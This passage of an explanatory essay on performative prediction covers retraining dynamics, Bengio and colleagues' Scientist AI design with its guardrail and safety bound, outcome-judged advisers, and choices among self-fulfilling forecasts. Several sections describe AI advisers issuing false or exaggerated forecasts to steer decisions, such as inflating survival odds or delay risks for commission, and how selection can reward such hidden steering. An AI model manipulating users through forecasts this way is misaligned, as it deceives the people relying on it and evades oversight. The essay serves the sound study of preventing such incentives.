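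*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges in more cases than retraining on only the latest round, and can converge faster. Suppose officials respond to the epidemic forecast gradually, so that f(p) = 1 − p. If the first forecast is 40%, ordinary retraining alternates between 60% and 40% forever. A developer who pools the records of the first two rounds gets 50%, which is correct.

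The developer doesn't need to know the reaction function, only the outcomes that followed each forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the result holds even when no perfect private forecast is possible. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for other procedures that take the outcome as given. Prediction markets, for instance, settle close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight.

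A system with no incentive to steer outcomes can still change them substantially. In the inflation example, retraining from the 20% baseline ends at 40%, which doubles the chance of high inflation even though no step in the process was designed to do so. Perdomo shows more generally that accurate social predictions are often undesirable. In the bank example, retraining can end at either 10% or 90%, and a developer who prefers one of them has to choose by some other rule.

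A developer can also reintroduce the incentive by choosing between versions of a system. Suppose the developer deploys ten versions in ten similar towns and keeps the one with the best score. In the drift example, a version that announces 80% scores better than one that announces 70%. This selection rewards influence even if each version learned only from fixed records.

### Separating claims from facts

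The Scientist AI design is meant to block every such route. Its core is a predictor that estimates the probability of statements written in ordinary language, mathematics or code. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior belief and a fixed set of records. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports this probability regardless of the effects of doing so. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the records are thin or misleading.

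The records themselves pose a problem, because much human writing is meant to influence what happens. A central banker may announce that inflation will stay low partly to keep it low. A system that learns to continue such text could also learn to make statements for their effect.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require the developer to rewrite the data before training, a step they call contextualisation. Every record must be either a fact or a communication act. Facts include direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements. Almost everything else becomes a communication act. For example, the record "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is true even though the claim inside it is false.

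The predictor must then explain why people made the claims they did. A second component, the Explainer, proposes explanations for each claim, and one of them must be that the claim is true. The banker may have said that inflation would stay low because it will, or because saying so calms the markets. Training adjusts the probabilities of both explanations. The user can then ask how likely low inflation is, instead of what a banker would say about it.

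This depends on the predictor learning to treat a bare statement as a claim about the world. Outside science, most of its records will be communication acts, so it will seldom see a bare statement confirmed directly. Bengio and colleagues still expect it to learn to distinguish what is true from what people say, because one fact can explain many people's statements much more briefly than a separate account of each speaker. They present this as an assumption to be tested experimentally.

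### Training without feedback from consequences

Consequence-invariant training never rewards, penalises or selects a system based on the effects of its deployed forecasts. Bengio and colleagues also rule out using predicted or desired effects as a basis. The rule applies to choosing between versions too, so a developer may not keep a version because it performed best in the ten towns. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences.

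The results of deployed forecasts may be added to the data for a later training run as ordinary records. Over several runs, this resembles repeated retraining, except that the records can also include the forecast the system announced.

Bengio and colleagues express the requirement mathematically as a symmetry. Suppose two possible futures are equally likely under the prior and the past doesn't distinguish them. Training must then treat a predictor the same as its counterpart with those two futures swapped. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the system announces, as long as this is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate.

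A system could use its forecasts to steer the marker to position 5 by announcing a 75% chance of a right step whenever the marker was below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it was above. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry can't do this, because if it announces 75% at position 3, it must announce 25% at position −3, where the steering system would also announce 75%.

The example also shows two limits, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. First, steering towards position 0 respects the symmetry, because it pushes left from 3 and right from −3, so the symmetry does not rule it out. Second, the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the system's language can express them. The first limit is important because the usual motive for steering is the reward for predictable outcomes. Under the quadratic rule that reward is itself symmetric, so mirror symmetry alone would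 not rule it out, though the plain ban on feedback from consequences does.

The requirement applies to the training process, not to the resulting predictor, which will almost certainly make some asymmetric errors. Bengio and colleagues concede that outsiders could hardly verify the property by testing the system's answers. They leave the exact relation between the plain ban and its mathematical version to future work.

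### Forecasts as interventions

A predictor trained this way still has to account for the effects of its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues treat each announcement as an intervention, an event set from outside. The developer trains the predictor to answer questions such as "how likely is high inflation if the system announces 30%?" In the inflation example, an accurate predictor answers 35%, so it is in effect estimating the reaction function.

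Treating the announcement as an intervention keeps the system from mistaking its own hypothetical announcement for evidence about existing conditions. If a well-informed adviser announces a 90% chance of a bank run, an observer may conclude that the bank's loans have gone bad. But when the system only supposes that it announces 90%, it should change its prediction of what depositors will do next, not its view of the loans.

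Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, then decides what to announce. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = the predictor's probability of the event if the system announces q.

For inflation, the scaffold's solution is 40%. If there are several solutions, it must choose by explicit rules that people can audit. If there is none, it may announce the forecast with the smallest gap. In the original epidemic example, that forecast is 50%, but the outbreak is then certain, so the forecast is still off by 50 percentage points.

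This division of labour keeps the predictor out of the choice of forecast, provided no training signal from the chosen forecast reaches it. It also requires good estimates of what would follow announcements that nobody has made. Heitzig raises this as an open question, because outcomes are observed only for the forecast that is announced. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect events and adding the results to the data. It is unknown whether lessons from such situations carry over to depositors or voters.

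### The guardrail

Before releasing a forecast, the scaffold checks whether doing so would make a harmful event more likely. The designers name the event, and the predictor estimates its probability both if the scaffold releases the forecast and if the scaffold withholds it. The scaffold gives no prediction if releasing the forecast would raise the event's log-odds (the natural logarithm of its odds) by a set amount or more.

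Suppose the harmful event is a bank run, which has a 10% chance of happening if the system stays silent. Announcing 90% would raise the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase (about 4.4 in log-odds), so any reasonable threshold would block the forecast. Announcing 10% would leave the odds unchanged, so that forecast would pass.

The guardrail therefore considers consequences, but through an explicit rule that people can inspect. One weakness is that the same predictor supplies the estimates of harm. If it underestimates the effect of announcing 90%, the guardrail won't block the forecast.

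### The safety bound

The central theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a predictor with errors of this kind. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Predictors drawn at random, as they are when training sets a network's initial values, can be sorted into bands by their distance from the honest posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

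The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C times the original share, and the original share is at most R, so averaging over the bands gives the result. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends mostly on whether C and R are small, and it doesn't establish either. It assumes only that C is finite, so it would still hold if C were a billion in the example above, but the bound would be useless.

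Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which would require the guardrail to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

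They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the number depends heavily on that assumption. A predictor that has wrongly learned that gradual influence is harmless could approve all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake. If the errors always occurred together, the share would be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, noting that their estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalises.

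The argument from rarity is also weaker when a single forecast can cause the harm. A newspaper can start a run by printing the 90% forecast once, so one failure of the guardrail is enough, though it must fail by a wide margin.

The argument that C is small depends on consequence-invariant training. This training doesn't reward predictors for being dangerous, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident, if they shared some feature that it does reward. The argument is plausible, but nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

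A simpler argument doesn't use C or R. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the honest posterior, so if that posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the trained system will be too. This argument doesn't cover predictors partway through training. Both arguments hold only if the guardrail works over a whole deployment, and many small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 forecasts raised the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01 and the increases accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, even though a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would have allowed every forecast.

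### Omissions and criticism

The theorem measures danger by the honest posterior, not by what would actually happen, so a predictor can count as safe and still release a harmful forecast if the data contain no sign of the hazard. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile questions, data chosen to produce a harmful posterior, and interactions between predictors. They only partly address the possibility that a network's internal knowledge differs from its output.

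Misuse is a particular concern with performative forecasts, because a predictor that can accurately estimate the result of every possible announcement can also help people choose the announcement that gets the result they want. Someone who has bet against the bank could ask which forecast would make a run most likely, and then publish it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues more broadly that the guarantee covers only the predictor itself, and that people can give the predictor goals by building other software around it. Preventing that depends on governance, not on any property of the predictor.

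*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the programme would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents, and questions whether a system that can't model itself could predict the world. The 2026 design partly answers the second point, since its predictor models the effects of its own announcements.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that publishes research and interviews on careers and global problems, that making AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. These are large changes, however. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualisation but provides no finished algorithm, and it rules out starting from an existing language model, so a developer would have to train the predictor from scratch. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment: training an existing model further with their objective and rewritten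 data, then comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models.

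## Judging advice by its results

A predictor that gains nothing from its influence can still harm the people who act on its forecasts. The remedies so far mostly try to keep the adviser honest, but people usually seek advice to make something turn out better. If advice is meant to influence outcomes, it is natural to judge an adviser by what happens to people when someone uses that adviser.

Accuracy can be a misleading way to judge a forecast that people act on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital forecast. One predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can arrange follow-up care. Like the school districts' graduation forecasts, it looks wrong if that care works. The other predicts which patients will die. If doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the forecast can look accurate because it helped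 cause the deaths it predicted. A hospital that judged both forecasts by their accuracy might drop the useful one and keep the dangerous one.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) work out when this happens. In their main example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It reserves the treatment for the patients likely to live longest, using a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours get lower forecasts, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

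Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and the hospital used to give them all radiotherapy. Radiotherapy doesn't affect survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones. The hospital now treats only patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 50%.

| Tumour | Forecast | Survivors when the hospital treated everyone | Survivors when it follows the forecast |
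|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the model appears to work better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use the AUC to measure how well it ranks patients. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment widens the gap between the two groups.

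A helpful forecast can lower the measured accuracy of the model that made it. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of a heart attack for 100 untreated people and a 20% risk for another 100. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The number of heart attacks falls from 60 to 40, but the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, falls from 0.62 to 0.50. That is no better than chance, because both groups now have the same risk.

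Other measures of accuracy don't distinguish the two cases either. In both, the model forecasts 40% for the affected group, the event happens to 20% of them, and the average quadratic score improves by 0.02.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting with two groups of patients. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one. Now they treat only the group with the higher forecast, and the mix of patients stays the same. The model does harm if it leads doctors to withhold a treatment that helps a group or to give one that hurts it. If the treatment makes the forecast outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC rises. So whether a rise accompanies harm or benefit depends on whether the outcome is good or bad and whether doctors used to treat everyone or no one.

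| Outcome the model forecasts | Whom doctors treated before | What a rise in AUC means |
|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Everyone | Harm |
| Good, such as survival | No one | Benefit |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Benefit |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | No one | Harm |

A fall in AUC means the reverse in each row. In the radiotherapy case, for example, a hospital that used to treat everyone can change outcomes only by withdrawing treatment from patients with low forecasts, so a rise in AUC means that fewer of those patients survive.

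A model's accuracy on past records does not protect against harm after deployment. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some models were harmful even though their AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1.

A calibration check, which tests whether an event happens as often as forecast, would reveal the gap between 40% and 20%. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if doctors treat patients as they did before, or if the treatment they change has no effect on those patients. Calibration can therefore show that a model changed outcomes, but not whether the change was good. Retraining would remove even this signal, because the new forecast for fast-growing tumours would be 20%, which is correct as long as the hospital keeps withholding the treatment.

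They recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which the organisers choose at random which doctors can use the model, then compare the average outcomes of the two groups' patients. Comparing one hospital's outcomes before and after deployment is weaker, because other policies may have changed at the same time. They also suggest forecasting survival under each treatment, the conditional forecasting discussed earlier. If doctors saw that radiotherapy raised survival from 20% to 40% for one group of patients and made no difference for the other, they would treat the right patients. But this hospital has always treated everyone, so its records can't show what happens to untreated patients.

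### Risk scores as guides to intervention

Judges in criminal courts use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date, to help decide whom to release. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argues that the debate over whether these scores are accurate and fair has neglected what they are for. The paper argues that courts should ask which intervention would lower a person's risk.

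A score based on age and criminal record can help a court decide whom not to release, but not how to make anyone less likely to reoffend. A high score that leads to a prison sentence can also help cause the crime it predicts, because prison weakens family ties and damages job prospects.

The factors that best predict crime are not always worth changing. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example in which heavy policing both increases arrests and makes people resent the police. Resentment therefore predicts who will be arrested again, so a court might send resentful people to therapy. If the heavy policing continues, the therapy won't reduce arrests, because resentment doesn't cause them.

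Suppose a court has one place on a treatment programme that would lower one defendant's risk of reoffending from 60% to 55% and another's from 40% to 20%. If the court gave the place to the defendant with the higher risk score, it would choose the first, even though the programme would reduce the second's risk by four times as much. This would happen even if the scores were perfectly accurate. The court needs forecasts of how much the programme would change each defendant's risk.

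Such forecasts depend on evidence about causes, which Barabas and colleagues would get from randomised trials where possible. They would use machine learning to find factors worth testing, then run trials to learn which ones matter. Such trials are rare in criminal justice. In a survey that Barabas and colleagues cite, only 16% of evaluated interventions had been tested in a randomised trial. Some critics object to leaving a vulnerable control group without help, but Barabas and colleagues reply that medicine has long had rules for running such trials ethically.

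### Advisers with a stake in the decision

Anyone judging advice by its results has to decide whose results to count. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a loan default costs the lender money and also impoverishes the borrower, but that developers typically leave the borrower's loss out of the model. The adviser may also gain or lose from the outcome.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* uses the example of a mayor planning an outdoor ceremony. She will rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold, say 50%, and use the park otherwise. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if she rents it. Suppose this gain is worth 0.05 on the same scale as his quadratic score. If he believes the chance of rain is 40%, his expected score from an honest report is −0.24. Reporting 51% lowers his expected score to about −0.25 but adds the private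 gain of 0.05, for a total of about −0.20. He would exaggerate whenever his true estimate was between about 28% and 50%.

The mayor can fix this by paying the forecaster the quadratic score, minus 0.05 if she rents the hall. The deduction cancels his private gain from the rental, so only the score affects his choice of report, and he again does best by reporting honestly. In this model, every payment that secures honesty is a proper score minus the adviser's private benefit from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster can check afterwards what she decided.

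The forecaster must also be willing to take part. If he thinks the mayor will rent the hall without a forecast, he can get 0.05 by saying nothing. An honest forecast of 50% would earn him only −0.25, so she has to add at least 0.30 to every payment to be sure of his help. In general, the cost grows with the adviser's stake in the decision, so users do better with advisers who have little to gain or who want the same things they do.

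The payment fully removes the forecaster's incentive to lie only if the mayor knows the size of his private gain. If her estimate of it is off by at most 0.01, he can gain at most 0.01 by lying, and under the quadratic rule this limits the lie to 10 percentage points. A lie that small can change her decision only when his true estimate is close to her threshold, where she is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall. The wrong choice is then only slightly worse for her.

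### How far a firm can move people

The mayor deals with one forecaster about one event, but a company's AI adviser may influence millions of people. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a measure of this influence. A firm's performative power is the largest change in behaviour, averaged across people, that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm.

Performative power limits what a firm can gain by steering. Steering can improve the firm's accuracy by at most 4LP, where P is its performative power and L is the fastest rate at which its prediction loss changes as people's behaviour changes. A firm with no performative power can therefore do no better than fit its model to existing data.

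In one model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Good alternatives reduce that power. If two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes and people always choose the better one, neither firm has any power. An AI adviser that has learned a user's habits over several years would be much harder to replace.

When many competing firms each serve an equal share of the public and aim for accuracy, no single firm can influence people much, so each does best with a forecast close to a self-consistent one. If the firms collude, for example because they have the same owners, they together have a monopoly's power and all choose the performatively optimal forecast.

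Researchers can measure performative power without knowing a firm's algorithm or its aims. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 volunteers. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the change also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the top result lost 66% of its clicks. The researchers designed the experiment around a European antitrust case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own shopping service in search results.

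The measure covers power, not harm, and Hardt and colleagues treat high performative power as a reason for regulators to investigate further.

### A company that earns from its users' choices

Suppose a company offers a free AI travel adviser and earns a commission on each booking. A traveller can go by train or take one of two flights, and both flights cause pollution that harms other people.

| Option | Benefit to the traveller | Commission for the company | Cost to other people |
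|---|---|---|---|
| Train | $80 | $5 | $0 |
| Morning flight | $100 | $10 | $40 |
| Evening flight | $90 | $25 | $40 |

The morning flight is best for the traveller, the evening flight is best for the company, and the train is best if everyone's gains and losses count equally. An adviser that aims for commission could exaggerate the risk of a delay to the morning flight. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite research on "predatory predictions", in which a firm has an economic incentive to raise false alarms of this kind.

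The mayor's solution of paying for honesty would work here, but it would cost the traveller more than the better flight is worth. The company loses $15 in commission when the traveller takes the morning flight instead of the evening one, and the traveller gains only $10. A rule that set the same commission for every booking would remove the bias more cheaply, but the traveller would then choose the morning flight, and the pollution would still harm other people. Getting the traveller onto the train would take a public decision, such as a tax on flights.

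Suppose the company can change the choices of at most 12 in every 100 travellers by changing its forecasts. Its performative power, measured as the share of choices that change, is then 0.12. Moving those 12 people from the morning flight to the evening one earns the company $180 and costs the travellers $120. Moving them to the train instead would cost the travellers $240 and save other people $480. Performative power is 0.12 in both cases, so a regulator would also need to know which option the company moves people to and how to weigh one group's losses against another's gains.

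### The case against rewarding results

The main objection to judging advisers by results is that it gives them a reason to steer decisions with false forecasts. If the cancer hospital rewarded its AI adviser for each survivor, the adviser could forecast 90% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours so that they received radiotherapy. Twenty more patients would survive, but the forecast would be false and would badly mislead any patient who used it to plan the months ahead. Rewarding the adviser with a share of the benefit has the same weakness.

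Someone also has to define a good result. Survival alone is a poor measure in the radiotherapy example, because the hospital wanted to spare patients the side effects. Treating everyone and treating only the patients with fast-growing tumours both produce 100 survivors, but treating everyone gives 100 people a treatment that doesn't extend their lives.

Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar dilemma set out by Khosrowi. People who welcome a forecast's influence may let their values shape the model until nobody trusts it, but trying to cancel that influence may mean giving up the good it could do.

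### Choosing an adviser by trial

Supporters of the results view can reply that a user can judge an adviser by its results without training it on them. A hospital could take several finished models, each trained only to predict, compare them in a randomised trial, and keep the one whose patients did best. The models would not learn from the trial, so it would not give them an incentive to steer outcomes.

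This reply is only partly right. Choosing between versions by their results can reward influence even if no version learns from those results, as in the earlier example of the ten towns. Consequence-invariant training therefore rules out this kind of selection. Hardt and colleagues likewise list choosing a model by randomised experiment as one of the methods that let a firm benefit from steering.

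This matters more when there are more candidates. Suppose one model in a thousand happens to distort its forecasts so that the measured result improves but unmeasured harm occurs. A hospital that compares three models has about a 0.3% chance of including such a model. A company that compares a thousand has a 63% chance, and if one is included and the trial is precise enough, the company will probably pick it. If developers then build new versions from the winner and test again, the process becomes a slow form of training on results.

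Trials also need many patients. Detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40%, as in the radiotherapy example, takes nearly 400 patients in each group by the usual statistical standards, and more if the trial randomises doctors instead of patients. Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about a hundred times as many. A trial of 400 would probably miss a fault that harms one patient in 10,000. Each major update to the model would also need a new trial.

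Some forecasts can't be tested in trials. A hospital can give a model to half its doctors, but a newspaper can't show a forecast of a bank run to half the depositors and expect the other half to be unaffected. Judging advice by its results therefore works better in medicine and schooling than in economic forecasting, where everyone affected may react to the same announcement.

It also matters who runs the trial. A hospital that compares three models on survival and side effects is unlikely to select for hidden harm. The travel company could use the same method to test thousands of versions on its customers and keep whichever earned the most commission. It would tend to keep versions that exaggerated delays to the morning flight, even if nobody at the company intended or noticed the exaggeration.

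## Which forecast to announce when several would come true

Judging advice by its results can reward hidden steering, and it requires someone to say which results are good. A user who tries to avoid both problems by asking only for an honest forecast, meaning one that is still correct after people have heard it, may leave the adviser with several to choose from. In the bank example, the newspaper can truthfully print a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, and its choice may determine whether the bank survives.

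The remedies lead to different answers here. A user who judges advice by its results has an obvious reason to announce 10%, while a user who asks only for accuracy has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. A developer who wants a predictor with no stake in outcomes doesn't want it to choose at all.

### Where payment and retraining lead

The table compares the three accurate forecasts. The last column shows how far off the forecast would be after one round of retraining if it started 1 percentage point away from the accurate number.

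| Forecast | Expected quadratic score | A 1-point error after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.4 points |
| 60% | −0.24 | 1.2 points |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.6 points |

The quadratic rule gives forecasts of 10% and 90% the same expected score, so rewarding accuracy gives the adviser no reason to prefer a safe bank to a failing one. The logarithmic rule also scores the two forecasts equally, at −0.33.

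Breaking the tie would not necessarily help. If the lowest accurate forecast were 12% instead of 10%, its expected quadratic score would be about −0.106. The adviser would then score higher by announcing 90%, but only because the failing bank would be slightly more predictable than the safe one.

The same bias exists when there are more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one self-consistent forecast is a weighted average of others, at least one of those others scores higher under any strictly proper scoring rule. An adviser who seeks the highest score will therefore never choose the averaged forecast.

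Retraining also does not settle on the middle forecast, because the reaction function's slope there is above 1, which makes small errors grow. The last column of the table gives the slope at each forecast.

The first forecast therefore determines whether retraining ends at 10% or 90%. Suppose two developers forecast runs at many similar banks, one starting at 59% and the other at 61%. After 10 rounds of retraining, their forecasts are 52% and 67%. After 20 rounds they are 13% and 86%. After 30 they are about 10% and 90%, and so are the actual chances of a run.

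### An accident or a written rule

Oesterheld and colleagues think it is probably safer to let the starting point determine the forecast than to let the score determine it, because nothing in the procedure would then favour a more predictable world. This is a reasonable preference for a very capable system whose aims nobody can check. But depositors who lose their savings because a developer started at 61% are harmed just as much as if the system had aimed for that outcome. A developer who understands the reaction function can also choose the starting point for its effect.

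The same paper acknowledges that accuracy isn't all that matters, and that a system that takes its influence into account should choose good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones. It also suggests using such systems only for questions with a single, desirable self-consistent forecast, which would rule out the bank case.

In the 2026 Scientist AI design, people write the selection rule in advance and others can audit it. Bengio and colleagues list several acceptable criteria, including accuracy on past data, how closely a forecast satisfies the self-consistency condition, and the predicted probability of harm. Only the last can separate the three forecasts in the bank example, because all three are exactly self-consistent and the predictor's accuracy on past data is the same whichever number is announced. If the designers have named a bank run as the harmful event, the separate code that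 selects the forecast will announce 10%.

This code chooses a forecast for its effect, but only from among correct ones and by a rule that anyone can read. The rule is hard to write. Bengio and colleagues say that people must define harm, and they leave open whether designers will do so correctly. They argue that the definition need not be perfect, because it doesn't affect how the predictor is trained.

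A mistaken definition would still affect what the public hears. Suppose the bank has been hiding losses that grow every month. A run today might do less damage than a larger failure next year, but a rule that always minimised the chance of a run would keep depositors in the bank until that failure.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig would take the choice away from the AI by having it report a set of probabilities, fixed by a mathematical rule.

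Requiring the announced set to contain the probability that results from the announcement isn't enough. In the startup example, 10% alone and 90% alone would both pass this test, so the AI would still have to choose between them. "Between 0% and 100%" would also always pass, but it gives the founder no information.

His stricter requirement is that the set contain exactly the probabilities that could result from the different ways the founder might use the answer, whether she acts on all of it, part of it, or none of it. No use of the answer can then make it false. The AI reports the smallest set that meets this requirement.

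The AI can build this set step by step, starting with the case where it gives no answer. In the numerical version of the example, the founder's company has a 40% chance of success if she hears nothing, so the set must contain 40%. If she reads "40%", the chance falls to 31%, so the set must contain 31% too. The set now has two numbers, which she could use in four ways.

| What the founder acts on | Resulting chance of success |
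|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 31% | 23% |
| Both 31% and 40% | 27% |

The last row assumes that she reacts to the midpoint of the numbers she is given. It also assumes that uncertainty pulls the outcome towards 40%, more strongly when the numbers are further apart. The set now has four numbers, which allow 16 uses, and it keeps growing in the same way. It eventually fills the range from 10% to about 26%, with scattered values above that up to 40%. It never includes 80% or 90%, because 80% is a threshold. A founder who starts below it and keeps asking for an updated forecast ends up at 10%.

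A set with gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers requiring the answer to be an unbroken interval. The founder would then hear "10% to 40%". He proves that, under two conditions, the smallest interval always runs from the baseline probability to the self-consistent forecast that a user would reach by starting at the baseline and asking repeatedly. The outcome must rise smoothly with the forecast, and the reaction to a range must always lie between the reactions to the numbers in it. The founder's reaction to uncertainty breaks the second condition, but her smallest interval is still 10% to 40%.

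If depositors meet these conditions, the newspaper prints "10% to 30%" when the chance of a run without a forecast is 30%, and "70% to 90%" when it is 70%. This baseline determines which forecast is announced, as the first forecast does in retraining. It's a better basis for the choice because it is a fact about the bank that the developer can't pick. But a shaky bank gets an alarming range, and its depositors never see the 10% forecast, which would have been just as true and would probably have saved the bank.

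Running the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable forecast instead can produce a false answer. If the founder's baseline were 60%, the nearest stable forecast would be 90%. But a founder who acted on "60%" would have a 54% chance of success, which lies outside that interval.

### What the set guarantees and what it costs

A set that meets the strict requirement always exists, even when no single forecast is correct. In the original epidemic example, the set is 0% and 100%, and one of the two will be right whatever officials do with it. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary probability. The rule also treats an event and its opposite alike, so it favours neither success nor failure.

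People still have to choose between a shorter answer and a longer one. The longer one, which Heitzig describes as an alternative, starts from the baseline and every self-consistent forecast, so the founder gets the whole range from 10% to 90%. The shorter answer keeps what the AI says to a minimum, while the longer one treats all the self-consistent forecasts alike. Heitzig leaves open which is better. But people can make this choice once, before anyone asks a question, so the AI can't adapt it to the outcome of a particular case.

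The guarantee also covers only what happens, so the user can still act on a number that is too high. If the founder acts on 40%, her chance of success becomes 31%, which is inside the range she was given but lower than the chance she planned for.

Many decisions need a single number. Suppose she will leave her job only if the company has at least a 25% chance of succeeding. Given a forecast of 10%, she would stay, but given a range of 10% to 40%, she wouldn't know what to do or which end was more likely. She would have to decide how cautious to be. Heitzig thinks this choice belongs with her rather than the AI, though she may have asked the AI because she found it hard to make.

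A range can also change the outcome by being vague. In his example, telling the founder "10% to 90%" leaves her with a chance of about 41%, whereas telling her "90%" would have given her a 90% chance. In the epidemic example, the answer "0% or 100%" is useless to officials, but they could learn from the conditional forecast discussed earlier that distancing would prevent the outbreak.

Ranges are hard to score because a single success or failure can't contradict "10% to 40%". Heitzig avoids this by having the AI privately predict the single probability that will follow each possible announcement. An ordinary scoring rule then grades the prediction for the announcement the AI actually makes.

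### Beliefs that make themselves true

Philosophers have asked a similar question about belief. If believing something will make it true, is that a reason to believe it? Hilary Greaves set out several test cases in 2013, and Konek and Levinstein replied in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017).

In one case, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so any level of confidence is correct. Greaves still feels pulled towards the extremes, because only 0% or 100% confidence will match what actually happens. The extremes also score best under the quadratic rule, where Bob's expected penalty is 0.25 at 50% confidence and zero at 0% or 100%.

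A second case makes pursuing accuracy look absurd. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out to play. If she makes herself certain that the first child is not there, all ten will come out.

| What Emily believes about the visible child | Expected penalty for that belief | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
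|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly there | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Certainly not there | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily would have more accurate beliefs overall if she denied what she can plainly see. An adviser that makes many forecasts at once could have the same incentive, and misreport one of them to make the others easier to get right.

Konek and Levinstein reply that a belief can be judged by how well it fits the world or by how much accuracy a person would bring about by adopting it. Denying that the child is there does well by the second standard but badly by the first, since Emily would know that her belief was false. They argue that rational belief depends on fit, because a belief is supposed to match the world, while an action is supposed to change it. Emily should therefore believe that the child she sees is there.

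This handles Emily's case but doesn't help Bob choose how confident to be. Whatever level of confidence he has already meets the standard of fit, so accuracy gives him no reason to change it. His wish to survive is an excellent reason to be confident, but it has nothing to do with accuracy.

Oesterheld and colleagues connect the debate to AI advisers. An adviser that maximises its score resembles a person who judges each belief by how accurate it would be if adopted, and so chooses an extreme one. A system that is repeatedly retrained resembles a person who looks for a belief that still seems right once held. In the bank example, this second person could accept any of the three numbers.

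The argument from fit applies less directly to forecasts than to beliefs, because publishing a forecast is an action. The newspaper's AI can know exactly how depositors would react to each number before anyone decides which to print, and that knowledge has to fit the world. Choosing between 10% and 90% is then a practical decision. Making it for the depositors' sake isn't dishonest, though printing a false 2% to calm them would be. This is a good reason to separate estimating people's reactions from choosing what to announce, as the Scientist AI design does and Heitzig proposes.

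### What would settle a particular case

Knowing the reaction function can remove the need to choose, because many questions may have only one self-consistent forecast. But bank runs are too rare, and banks too different from one another, for a newspaper to learn the function from experience.

Governments can sometimes change the reaction function instead. If deposit insurance halved the chance of a run after every possible forecast in the bank example, only one self-consistent forecast would remain, at about 4%, so nobody would have to choose which forecast to announce.

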